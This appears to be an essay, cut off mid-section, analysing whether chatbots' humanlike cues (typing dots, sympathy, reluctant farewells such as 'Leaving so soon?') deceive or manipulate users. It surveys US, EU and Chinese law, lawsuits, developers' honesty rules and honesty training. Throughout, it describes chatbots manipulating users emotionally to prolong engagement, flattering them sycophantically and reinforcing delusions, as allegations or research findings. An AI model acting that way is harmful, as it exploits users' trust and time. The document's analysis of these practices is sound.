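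Whether a chatbot's sympathy is material depends on the product. The FTC presumes that a product's central characteristics matter to buyers, and concern for the user is arguably central to a companion app, though it isn't central to a train timetable service. A company could reply that a reasonable consumer knows software doesn't miss her. That reply is weaker for memory and pauses, because these differ between products and a consumer can't judge them from general knowledge of software.

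Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, even if they mislead no one. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. This could cover a chatbot's farewell that keeps users talking only out of politeness, although the FTC would have to show that the lost time, or a consequence of it, is a substantial injury.

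### European consumer and platform law

Under the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a commercial practice can mislead through its overall presentation "even if the information is factually correct". The practice must be likely to deceive the average consumer about one of several listed matters, which include a product's main characteristics and the trader's motives. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to a "transactional decision" they wouldn't otherwise have made.

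In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the European Commission interprets that phrase to cover more than purchases. Continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, can count. By the same reasoning, staying in a chat can count too. Under the guidance, nobody has to prove an intention behind a dark pattern.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similarly strict view of innocent mistakes in 2013. An Austrian travel agency had advertised that it alone could offer certain hotels on certain dates. The hotels had promised this, but they broke the promise without the agency's knowledge. The court held that a practice meeting the directive's definition of a misleading action is unfair, however careful the trader has been. Mary, whose phone showed her the wrong date, would be a deceiver under a rule like this if she were running a business.

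The directive's average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, but in 2024 the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. A lawyer could use this to argue that the directive protects people whose social habits mislead them, for example into thinking a chatbot is sad to see them go, provided the design is likely to deceive them.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, addresses deceptive design more directly. It prohibits online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban probably doesn't apply to most reluctant farewells, though many fit that description. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public,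 and a private conversation with a chatbot isn't public. A companion app on which users publish characters for others to talk to is closer to the definition, at least for that part of the service. Even there, Article 25 excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, partly to deal with dark patterns and addictive design. Its 2026 work program scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The proposal would create no duties until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it.

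### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2, 2025. Its Article 5 covers an AI system if:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- their objective or effect is to distort someone's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision;
- she therefore makes a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made; and
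- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" seems to make intention a requirement again, but "or effect" weakens that requirement. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the ban may cover a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rated it more highly for using them during training, even if nobody planned this. Omar, who let a testing tool choose "Leaving so soon?", therefore could not use the fact that he never read it as a defence.

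The significant-harm condition excludes far more. A farewell that delays an adult by half a minute doesn't meet it, though one that repeatedly kept a suicidal user from calling for help might. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm. Fines for violating either ban can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so authorities are unlikely to use the bans for ordinary cases of excessive warmth.

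A milder duty in Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that users learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the interaction. The duty doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances, or to some systems that the law authorizes for investigating crime. Article 50 doesn't restrict what the chatbot conveys afterward, so a companion app can comply with one clear notice even if its users keep responding to it as they would to a person.

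### Companion-chatbot laws in twelve states

American states have written rules specifically for chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, by the lawyers Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), compares the twelve companion-chatbot laws that states had passed by September 1. All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They differ more in which chatbots they cover and what else they restrict.

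| State | Chatbots covered | Main additional limits on how a chatbot behaves |
|---|---|---|
| New York (2025 law), Rhode Island | Those that sustain a humanlike relationship | No extra protections for minors |
| California (2025 law) | The same | For minors: reminders to take a break, no sexually explicit material |
| Hawaii, Oregon | The same | For minors: generally, reasonable measures against sexual content, manipulative engagement and emotional dependence |
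| Georgia | The same | As in Hawaii and Oregon, with a duty to estimate age in some cases |
| Washington | The same | As in Hawaii and Oregon; for all users, no express claim to be human |
| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Any that simulates human conversation | As in Hawaii and Oregon |
| Colorado | The same broad group | As in Hawaii and Oregon, with a duty to estimate age |
| Connecticut | The same broad group | No offering minors a chatbot that could foreseeably engage in listed harmful interactions |

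The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect when Tobey and colleagues wrote, and they said the others would take effect in 2027. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*, however, lists October 1, 2026, as the effective date for Connecticut's law.

The restrictions on engagement cover more than a chatbot's statements. Points or rewards for returning every day aren't true or false, and a child can understand how they work and still find it hard to stop. Washington's law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation. "I'm sad you're leaving" is an obvious example. "Leaving so soon?" could be another if a court found that it simulates one of these feelings.

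Adults get much less protection. Washington's rule for all users concerns an assertion, the express claim to be human, so a chatbot that told an adult "I'm an AI, and I've missed you" would comply.

The two earliest laws use relational cues mainly to identify which products to regulate. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, New York's 2025 law covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A company may continue all three if it reminds users that they are talking to an AI at the start of a session and at least every three hours. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, the definition in California's 2025 law, SB 243, refers to "anthropomorphic features" and the ability to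 meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It doesn't mention memory or unprompted questions.

### New York's list of unsafe features

A year later, New York restricted the cues themselves. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Eight of them bear on how a chatbot relates to a child. An operator may not provide a chatbot to a minor if, at any point in an interaction, it:

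- suggests that it is human, alive or experiencing human emotions;
- states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure;
- presents something as its personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal;
- flatters the user or is sycophantic;
- asks unsolicited questions about emotions, or comments on the user's emotions, beyond a direct response to what she wrote;
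- uses information about her health, well-being or personal matters that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session;
- is deceptive to minors about being mechanical and non-sentient; or
- simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general has identified in regulations.

The other four features concern self-harm and drug use, encouragement of secrecy or isolation, engagement that overrides safety guardrails, and sexual material.

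The words "suggests" and "implies" extend the law to what a chatbot conveys without asserting it. Several of the law's items don't depend on deception. An unsolicited question about a child's feelings counts as unsafe even if she understands that no one is concerned about her, and so does a remark about her sister that accurately repeats what the child said last week.

Where New York's law refers to deception, it sets a low threshold. Outputs are "deceptive as to minors" if they have the "capacity or tendency to deceive" them, including "credulous and unthinking minors". An output can meet this definition even if nobody intended to deceive and no child was deceived. Tarsney's definition of a deceptive statement also depends on a tendency, but New York's law gives a careless child's reaction as much weight as a thoughtful child's. The FTC, by contrast, considers consumers who act reasonably,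 even when they are children.

The law also covers more than companion apps, since it applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. The Business Council (2026), a New York business group, objected that the same wording in an earlier draft covered every generative AI tool that people can type or speak to. The final version changed the term for these systems from "advanced chatbot" to "covered AI companion" but kept the broad definition. It exempts systems for customer service, research, efficiency improvements or technical assistance if they can't respond on other topics, and systems that businesses use internally. A homework helper that can also chat about other topics isn't exempt.

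Adults may also notice the law's effects. An operator can provide the listed features only to users it has determined, by an approved method, are not minors. A user's own statement that she is over 18 isn't enough. Until she passes the check, the operator has to give her the version it would give a child. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it.

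### Praise and peanuts

The law may be hard to apply. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child confides something and the chatbot replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This reply could be encouragement or prohibited flattery.

A chatbot that tells a child it is proud of them may raise a bigger problem than flattery. Pride is a human emotion, so the statement suggests that the chatbot has one. It might also imply that the chatbot has authority over the child, since parents and teachers usually say such things. A developer could avoid both implications by having the chatbot write "It's good that you told someone." This wording doesn't imply a feeling, but it still praises the child, and an official might call it a personal opinion.

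A child who tells a chatbot about bullying or abuse may need encouragement to tell an adult too, but a developer afraid of a penalty might make the chatbot respond coldly. The law's supporters could answer that warmth from a program is what keeps such children from turning to people. The law permits a chatbot to direct the child to an adult and forbids it to discourage her from asking adults for help.

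In the other example, a child mentions a peanut allergy and the next day asks about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may prevent the chatbot from using the allergy to warn him, because it is information about his physical health from an earlier session and the provision has no exception for safety. Asking within twelve hours might not help, because the law doesn't define a session and the child may have opened a new one.

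If a child asks about the bar, the chatbot could still say that it contains peanuts, or ask whether the child has allergies, without using the stored remark. But a developer would have to anticipate the danger and build in a general warning, whereas a chatbot with access to the stored remark might recognize the danger by itself. The provision restricts using the information, so storing it isn't a violation.

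The example shows that the provision is broader than its likely purpose requires. "How is your sister?" can make a child think that the chatbot has been thinking about her, so there is a case for restricting such questions. A warning about peanuts suggests little more than that the system has a record of the allergy, which is true. A narrower rule could prohibit using stored confidences to simulate attachment or to keep a child talking, but allow their use for safety.

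Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who says the broad wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa reports another of the group's concerns, that the phrase "at any point" could make an operator liable for a single unexpected reply. A language model's replies vary, so even extensive testing can't rule out an unexpected one.

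### The free-speech objection

Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises free speech concerns under the First Amendment. It also warns that companies may have to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants.

The objection is stronger against some provisions than others. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so New York could defend its ban on suggesting to children that a chatbot is human, at least if a court considers the chatbot's messages commercial. The bans on flattery and personal opinions would be harder to defend. Praise such as "Your essay has a strong opening" may be accurate, and a law that prohibits opinions because they are opinions restricts speech by its content. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video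 games to minors and stressed that minors have free-speech rights too.

A court first has to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it was, in a lawsuit by a mother whose son had died by suicide after using Character.AI. The judge was deciding only whether the case could proceed, and left the question open. If outputs aren't speech, the companies lose their strongest argument, though they could still argue that the rules are too vague to follow. If outputs are speech, the state could more easily defend a rule against deceiving children than one restricting friendliness toward them.

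### California's reasonable measures

California took a different approach with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, and which became Chapter 190 of that year's laws (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). OpenAI supported the bill. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

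According to Brinsa, SB 1119 gives companies a defense that New York's law does not. It generally requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behavior, and adds risk assessments and independent audits. If a chatbot produces a bad reply, a company that has tested it, corrected the problems it found and passed an audit can cite this record in its defense.

Suppose a chatbot that has behaved well in a million conversations tells one child, "Please don't go, I'll be lonely." The operator may have violated New York law with that one sentence, whereas a California court would consider what the operator had done to prevent it. California's standard suits a technology whose exact output nobody can guarantee, but it could excuse an operator whose chatbot regularly makes children feel guilty, if the auditors never tested for guilt. How well the standard works will depend on whether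 audits cover whole conversations and the chatbot's responses to goodbyes, as well as single replies.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China adopted rules on human-like AI in 2026, after its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence. It also prohibited using "emotional traps" and other methods to induce unreasonable decisions.

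Some of its provisions were more concrete. Providers had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services offering emotional companionship had to provide a convenient exit and stop promptly when a user asked to leave, whether by button or by typing. An official could find a violation of the exit rule if a user had asked to leave and the service had kept going, without having to decide whether "Leaving so soon?" implies that someone would miss her.

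The draft applied to services that simulate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with users, so it covered adults as well as children. A regulator can check an exit rule by saying goodbye to the chatbot, but the ban on designing for dependence is harder to enforce because the regulator needs evidence of the company's goals.

### Lawsuits about design

In American courts, most arguments about chatbot design have so far come from complaints, which contain allegations, not findings. Kentucky's suit against the company behind Character.AI was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Kentucky alleges that the company's characters were "intentionally modeled to simulate friendship, empathy, and trust". It also makes the more conventional claims that the company told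 parents the service was safe and suitable for minors, and failed to warn them that a chatbot could assure a child it was real.

Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office calls ChatGPT a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect minors' data. It argues that the memory feature, which was on by default, lets the system simulate a personal connection. OpenAI's alleged motive, as the Miami Herald summarizes it, is that agreeing with users prolongs conversations, which produces more data and makes people more likely to buy a subscription. If Florida can prove this, it will have shown that OpenAI benefits from the impression of friendship. Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception requires that the system itself benefit, while Danaher's allows the beneficiary to be a third party.

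Florida's complaint also covers OpenAI's advertising at length. The state argues that the advertising presented ChatGPT as reliable without disclosing that it can be wrong. The complaint includes four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices, as well as counts of negligence, product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (Quartz, 2026). Florida could therefore win its case over the advertising without a court deciding whether feigned compassion deceives anyone.

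Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Iowa's attorney general accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". OpenAI replied that it has built protections for different ages, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. Arizona announced that its suit was about "Deceiving Arizonans about the Safety of ChatGPT", so the alleged deception is again in what the company told the public.

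This mix makes sense for prosecutors because a false statement about safety is easier to prove than a false impression of friendship, and the friendly design helps explain why people followed bad advice. Private plaintiffs have focused more on design. In a complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic". Another plaintiff blames persistent memory and "human-mimicking empathy cues" for her breakdown, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

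The Florida judge's decision of May 2025 gave such plaintiffs some support. The judge treated Character.AI as a product under product liability law where the mother's claims concerned the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed. Most of her claims could therefore go forward. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Product liability also doesn't require deception, since a jury can find a design dangerous even if it misled nobody.

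### The bad-day exchange under three rules

The FTC's test, the AI Act's ban and New York's new law would treat the same exchange differently. When the user said she had had a bad day, the chatbot showed typing dots and replied, "Oh no. Do you want to talk about it?" When she said goodbye, it asked, "Leaving so soon?"

Under the FTC's test, the dots alone would probably be lawful, because any false impression they gave would rarely affect a decision about the product. The sympathy and the farewell would be a closer case in a paid companion app. The FTC would need evidence, perhaps from a survey, that a significant minority of reasonable users believe the app cares about them or would miss them, and that this belief affects whether they stay or subscribe. The experiment on farewells provides evidence about staying but hardly any about belief, so the FTC would probably lose a deception case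 based on it. An unfairness case would be more likely to succeed if the company used such farewells on millions of people and knew that some of them were losing sleep.

The AI Act's ban wouldn't apply, because losing a few minutes of an evening isn't significant harm to an adult, whatever the company intended or the user came to believe. The company would also meet the separate duty of disclosure, either by giving notice or because users of a companion app obviously know they're talking to an AI.

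Under the New York law, the answer depends first on her age. If the operator knows that she is 15, "Oh no" is probably unlawful because it suggests a human emotion. "Do you want to talk about it?" is easier to defend because it responds directly to a subject she raised. If the chatbot had begun by asking how she was feeling, it would have broken the rule on unsolicited questions. "Leaving so soon?" is probably unlawful because it appeals to emotion and implies a relationship. It is unclear whether the dots are lawful. A credulous child might think they mean a person is typing, but the law defines deception in terms of the chatbot's outputs, and the app may display the dots without any output from the model. If she is 30 and has passed the age check, the law permits the whole exchange.

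## How honesty norms could cover more than statements

The law permits the whole bad-day exchange for most adults, so what a chatbot may do with them depends largely on its developer's rules. Some of these rules are honesty norms, which state what an AI system must do or avoid to count as honest. A norm against lying does not cover the exchange, because the exchange contains no lie. To apply to the dots, the "Oh no" or the farewell, a norm has to cover more than statements.

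### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave, with sample replies marked as compliant or as violations. One sample resembles the bad-day exchange. A user mentions feeling a bit sad and asks how the assistant is doing. In the compliant reply, the assistant says it is "chugging along as always", sympathizes, and asks, "Do you want to talk about it?" OpenAI rejects a reply in which the assistant complains that cosmic rays have been getting it down, because the assistant is pretending to have feelings. OpenAI also rejects a reply announcing that the assistant is a language model without feelings, calling it "not natural or empathetic".

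"Oh no" would probably pass as well, since another compliant reply begins with those words. In that example, a user claims that he will be punished unless the model picks a side in a debate. "Leaving so soon?" would fail, because the model should answer a goodbye with a goodbye, and even offering further help is a violation. But OpenAI objects to that offer because it ignores what the user wants, not because it is dishonest. The typing dots fall outside these rules, which apply to the model and not the app around it.

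By default, the rule on lying forbids a model from misleading people by intentionally saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It covers white lies, so the model may not assure someone who has cheated on a girlfriend that she will forgive it. Role-play and invented statistics for a satirical article are exempt because the user doesn't expect the truth. Neither prohibition mentions tone, pauses or questions. However, the rule also forbids covertly pursuing goals that shape "interaction patterns", which could cover a farewell meant to keep someone online.

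Companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can override this rule with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company doesn't want users to know that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4, so Fred complies by saying it isn't sure when a user asks directly. OpenAI warns that misleading people with its models may violate its separate usage policies. Companies can also override the rule on goodbyes and the default that a model should sound like a colleague and not a close friend. They can't override a rule against relationships that undermine a user's capacity or desire for human relationships. Under that rule, a model may tell a lonely user that it is there if she wants to talk, but not that it wishes it could hold her.

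OpenAI is less consistent about models expressing feelings. A model should not pretend to have feelings, but it may say that it "loves humanity" or is rooting for the user. If someone calls it their favorite AI, it may answer that this "means a lot" and that it looks forward to more conversations. It violates OpenAI's rules if it replies that being a favorite doesn't mean much to it. Spoken replies should be "contextually emotive", as if a person were speaking. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a June 2025 upgrade gave ChatGPT's voice mode more realistic pauses and better expression of emotions such as empathy.

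OpenAI has revised its rules since October 2025. In December it added principles for teenagers, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should relate to them and added a section on clarity about capabilities and limits. OpenAI describes the rules as a target in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It says it aims to benefit users, not to increase revenue or time spent in the app without benefit. In March 2026, it reported that it had reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in one model's replies. These resemble the "one more thing" message that delayed people most in the experiment on farewells.

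Anthropic relies more on its model's judgment. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes as teaching the chatbot how to think, not just what to do. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" with high standards of honesty. A person like that would presumably respond to bad news with some warmth and wouldn't delay someone who wanted to go to bed, but people can disagree more about what a general ideal requires than about a marked example.

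Google's DeepMind laboratory took a stricter approach in 2022 with Sparrow, a research chatbot. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese and colleagues published rules for Sparrow, including that it must not pretend to have a body or a human identity and must not build a relationship with the user. Asking a user "Leaving so soon?" would be hard to reconcile with the second rule.

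### Four norms and four cases

These rules combine several ideas of honesty, which give different results when a developer applies them separately. The table compares four norms on four cases: the bad-day exchange, a chatbot that plays a pirate because a user asked it to, a voice assistant that says "um" before giving a train time, and a chatbot that tells a user, "I'm just a program."

| Case | Assert no falsehoods | Create no false impression on purpose | Don't move users away from what they would believe if informed | Avoid listed cues |
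|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad-day exchange | Passes | Depends on why the company chose the cues | Depends on what users believe afterward | Fails if the list includes expressed emotion or reluctance at goodbye |
| Requested role-play | Passes if lines in character aren't assertions | Passes | Passes unless the user starts to believe the story | Fails unless the list makes an exception |
| "Um" | Passes | Depends on why the company added it | Depends on whether users take it for real hesitation | Fails if the list includes fillers |
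| "I'm just a program" | Passes, unless it amounts to a denial of all feeling | Passes if the company believes what it conveys | Depends on what the user believed before | Passes |

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposes the narrowest norm, which is that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. The standard doesn't depend on what a system believes or intends, so an outside judge can apply it by checking statements against the facts. It needs an exception for role-play, because a chatbot playing a pirate isn't presenting "I buried the gold on Tortuga" as true. But if the user steps out of the story to ask whether the chatbot will remember it tomorrow, the answer is an assertion, even in a pirate's voice.

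Evans and colleagues recognize that a true statement can mislead. They propose that people question a truthful system further, for example by asking whether its last answer was misleading. A user who wondered about "Leaving so soon?" could ask, "Will you be waiting for me?", and a truthful chatbot that runs only when she writes would have to say no. Tarsney objects that users may not ask the right follow-up questions. This objection is especially strong for signals that aren't statements. A user who senses that a chatbot is sorry to see her go may never put that impression into words, and between people it would be rude to ask whether the regret was real.

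A norm against deliberately creating false impressions would cover such signals and forbid Nora's typing dots. It fits ordinary morality and excuses honest mistakes. Under this norm, a company could not add "um" to suggest that its voice assistant is weighing a question, but it could add "um" to stop callers from talking over the answer.

The weakness of this norm is that purposes are hard to prove, and a company can protect itself by not finding out how its designs work. Omar could keep his farewell as long as nobody asked users why they came back. Some designers may have no clear purpose. Babel and colleagues cite research by Díaz and colleagues, who found that technology workers have no settled understanding of "humanlikeness" and argue that this creates hazards even without malicious intent. A stricter version of the norm would treat a false impression as deliberate if a company has evidence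 of it but leaves the design unchanged.

An honesty norm could judge a chatbot by its effects, regardless of purpose. Under this norm, which adapts Tarsney's definition of deception, a company would survey users before and after conversations and compare their beliefs with those of well-informed people. The bad-day exchange might pass, since the experiment with the caring panel found a change in people's impressions but not in their beliefs about chatbots. A romance that a user requested might fail if, after three months, she believed the character's love was real.

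According to Babel and colleagues, Tarsney proposes that developers disclose model versions, prompts and unedited outputs. The norm would work better with this disclosure, because a company could not pass the test by hiding its instructions. But it would still not protect a user who stays in a conversation out of politeness, without believing anything false.

A list of forbidden cues would protect her too, and anyone can check a transcript against it. Sparrow's rules and New York's law for minors partly work this way. Such a list could draw on DeVrio and colleagues' classification of the expressions that make language technologies seem human. However, a list doesn't account for context unless its writers anticipate it, so it could prevent an adult from hearing a sad pirate story she had asked for. It also misses any cue that its writers didn't think of. If a company banned "Leaving so soon?",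 Omar's testing tool might select "Your weekly summary is almost ready" instead.

Developers can combine these norms. A list suits reluctant farewells, which are easy to recognize and do little for users. Sympathy is more useful and varied, so it makes more sense to judge it by what users come to believe.

### When a denial misleads

A chatbot that writes "I'm just a program" is saying something literally true, but "just" suggests that nothing more is going on, and many users would conclude that the chatbot has no feelings. That conclusion is disputed. Nolan reports that Anthropic entertains the idea that Claude might have "some kind of consciousness or moral status". Researchers have also found emotion-like states that influence a model's behavior, though this doesn't show that the model feels anything.

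If a user asks a model whether it is conscious, OpenAI treats a confident no as a violation. The model may not give a confident yes either, and should explain that the question is open. OpenAI calls this a practical choice and says it reflects the current scientific consensus. The model also shouldn't bring up the subject unprompted.

Judged by its effect on beliefs, a denial can correct one user and mislead another, depending partly on what each believed before. Suppose an informed person would put the probability that a particular chatbot has feelings at 0.15, and that "I'm just a program" lowers every user's estimate to 0.01. A user who started at 0.8, because her companion app often says it loves her, is now much closer to the informed view. But a user who started at 0.2 was off by only 0.05, and is now off by 0.14.

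A cold manner can mislead people even if the model never denies having emotions. If training makes a model write flatly while states resembling dismay or affection still shape its answers, its style hides part of how it works. This would be what Danaher calls hidden state deception. A user may also take coldness as a sign of impartiality and put too much trust in a system that agrees with her as readily as a warm one would.

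Leaving the question open has risks too, because a user attached to a companion app may take "researchers disagree" to mean yes. In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues discuss the harms of presenting an AI system as something close to a person, including by writing about Claude's "consciousness" and "wellbeing" in its constitution. They recommend that Anthropic anchor the constitution's undefined ethical terms in human rights law.

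A chatbot could reduce this risk by saying that the question is open and adding facts its developer can check. It could tell the user that nobody knows whether systems like it have feelings, but that it runs only when she writes to it, so it won't be waiting for her. If the product does work this way, that answer gives her more information than "I'm just a program" and corrects the belief most likely to affect her evening plans.

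### Warmth as a manner of speaking

A defender of warm chatbots can argue that speaking warmly isn't making a claim. Someone who begins a letter "Dear Mr. Lopez" isn't asserting that he is dear to them, and a shop assistant who says "Lovely to see you" isn't claiming to be delighted. On this view, warmth is a manner of speaking, like an accent, and honesty concerns only what people put forward as true. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument, since it lets models answer "How are you?" naturally where there is "no intention or likelihood" of making the user think that the model is human.

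The argument works for phrases that have become empty through use. People write "Dear" even to opponents in a lawsuit, so the word isn't evidence of affection. But people write "Oh no" in response to only some messages, so from a friend it is evidence of dismay. Manner can also convey a message, as in Grice's example of the unkind review. OpenAI's condition is too narrow as well, since a user who is certain that she is talking to an AI can still overestimate its attachment to her.

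Distinguishing warmth about someone's situation from warmth about a relationship makes the argument more defensible. A night nurse can say "Oh no" or "Do you want to talk about it?" to a patient she has just met without leading him to think she will miss him next week. But "Leaving so soon?" suggests that the speaker wants his company. A chatbot's sympathy may suggest a feeling it doesn't have, though it implies much less about the future than a show of attachment does.

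### Proposals for less humanlike chatbots

Some designers would remove most such cues by default. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, objects to simulated typing, pauses for thought, interjections such as "hmm" and "Ouch!", and phrases like "I remember", and doesn't think disclosure is enough. A companion app could support a user without writing "I also feel that way sometimes", and roboticists already deliberately build robots that don't look human.

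Luria acknowledges that such chatbots won't be easy to design. "I remember", for example, is a short way to tell a user that the system has stored her words. "Your saved notes mention a sister" would be more accurate but would sound odd in a chat.

Babel and colleagues would require stronger reasons for more humanlike designs. In their framework, Level 1 should be the standard for most uses, where a system has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine, for instance by saying "I am just a robot". Level 2, the implicit level, needs a strong reason, such as better learning or healthier habits. Level 3, the explicit level, is acceptable only in rare cases, such as when a life is at stake. A chatbot can't be at Level 0, which is for systems that claim no human qualities, because conversing in language is already humanlike.

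The bad-day exchange probably belongs at Level 2, so a companion app would have to justify it. But the framework lets a system return to Level 1 easily. A robot vacuum cleaner that announces, "I love to vacuum!" only has to add that it was kidding and is a robot that can't really love things. This is probably too lenient, since people may keep responding out of habit after a correction.

The correction may also claim too much. Babel and colleagues describe themselves as agnostic about AI sentience but also state that machines currently cannot have emotions. Someone agnostic about sentience should be wary of a standard reminder that rules out feelings.

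At every level, they want users to give consent in a dialogue about the system's goals, methods and risks. This would tell people far more than a clause in the terms of service. It suits an exercise coach, because a user can agree beforehand that the program will say "I believe in you!" It is a poor fit for one of their examples of Level 3, in which a system tells a suicidal person, "I will miss you if you die." Many people in that situation won't have agreed to anything in advance, and a crisis is a bad time for a long conversation about methods and risks.

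Bhat and Long focus on what users understand. They distinguish emotional plausibility from emotional truth, which is roughly the difference between seeming to understand someone's feelings and actually understanding them, and call the misleading appearance "affective misinformation". They offer five principles for "literacy-first design", which includes making a chatbot seem less human so that users form a clearer idea of what it is. They also propose interventions in emotionally charged conversations to prevent mistaken beliefs about the relationship and keep the system from amplifying emotions. In the bad-day exchange, a designer following this approach might keep the offer to talk but replace the typing dots with a progress bar. Like Babel and colleagues, though, Bhat and Long treat it as settled that current systems feel nothing, so notices based on their view could mislead in the same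 way as "I'm just a program".

### What users gain from humanlike conversation

Making chatbots less humanlike could have drawbacks for users. Babel and colleagues note that people behave more positively toward humanlike systems, and cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot can be an effective tutor or companion if it is open about its lack of agency. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and that feeling heard helped explain the effect. A user can feel heard because the replies fit what she wrote, without believing that anyone cares about her.

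The same influence can work against her. In an experiment that Babel and colleagues describe, a small humanoid robot tried to sway people's guesses about how many jelly beans were in a jar. It had significantly more influence when it made an irrelevant emotional appeal, saying that using its guess would make it happy, than when it cited a count by its vision system. A coach that gets people to exercise by saying it believes in them could use the same technique to sell them a subscription.

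Expressive replies also make some mistakes easier to notice. Suppose a user writes that her sister's biopsy came back negative, which is good news, and the chatbot answers, "Oh no." She can see at once that the chatbot has misunderstood and correct it. If it had answered "Noted", she might not have discovered the error until it affected later advice.

Some cues contribute more to these benefits than others. "Do you want to talk about it?" helps a user who wants to continue, but "Leaving so soon?" doesn't help someone who has already said goodbye. The wellness app Flourish didn't use such replies, so an app can support people without trying to keep them from leaving.

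## Training and testing models for honesty in what they do not state

A developer that has chosen an honesty norm still has to train its model to follow the norm and test whether it does. The usual methods check statements, so they miss most of the bad-day exchange. Researchers have also begun to measure what a listener ends up believing and how humanlike a reply sounds.

### Rewarding true statements

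Honesty training usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects questions with known answers, or situations that tempt a model to say something false.
2. The model answers them.
3. A judge, often another language model, compares the statements in each answer with the facts or with the model's own beliefs. To find out what the model believes, the developer can ask the same question in a neutral setting, where nothing tempts the model to shade its answer.
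4. Answers that match earn a reward, and training adjusts the model so that it gives such answers more often.

The choice in the third step matters when a model has wrongly learned that there is a seahorse emoji. If it tells a user that the emoji exists, its claim fails the comparison with the facts but passes the comparison with its beliefs.

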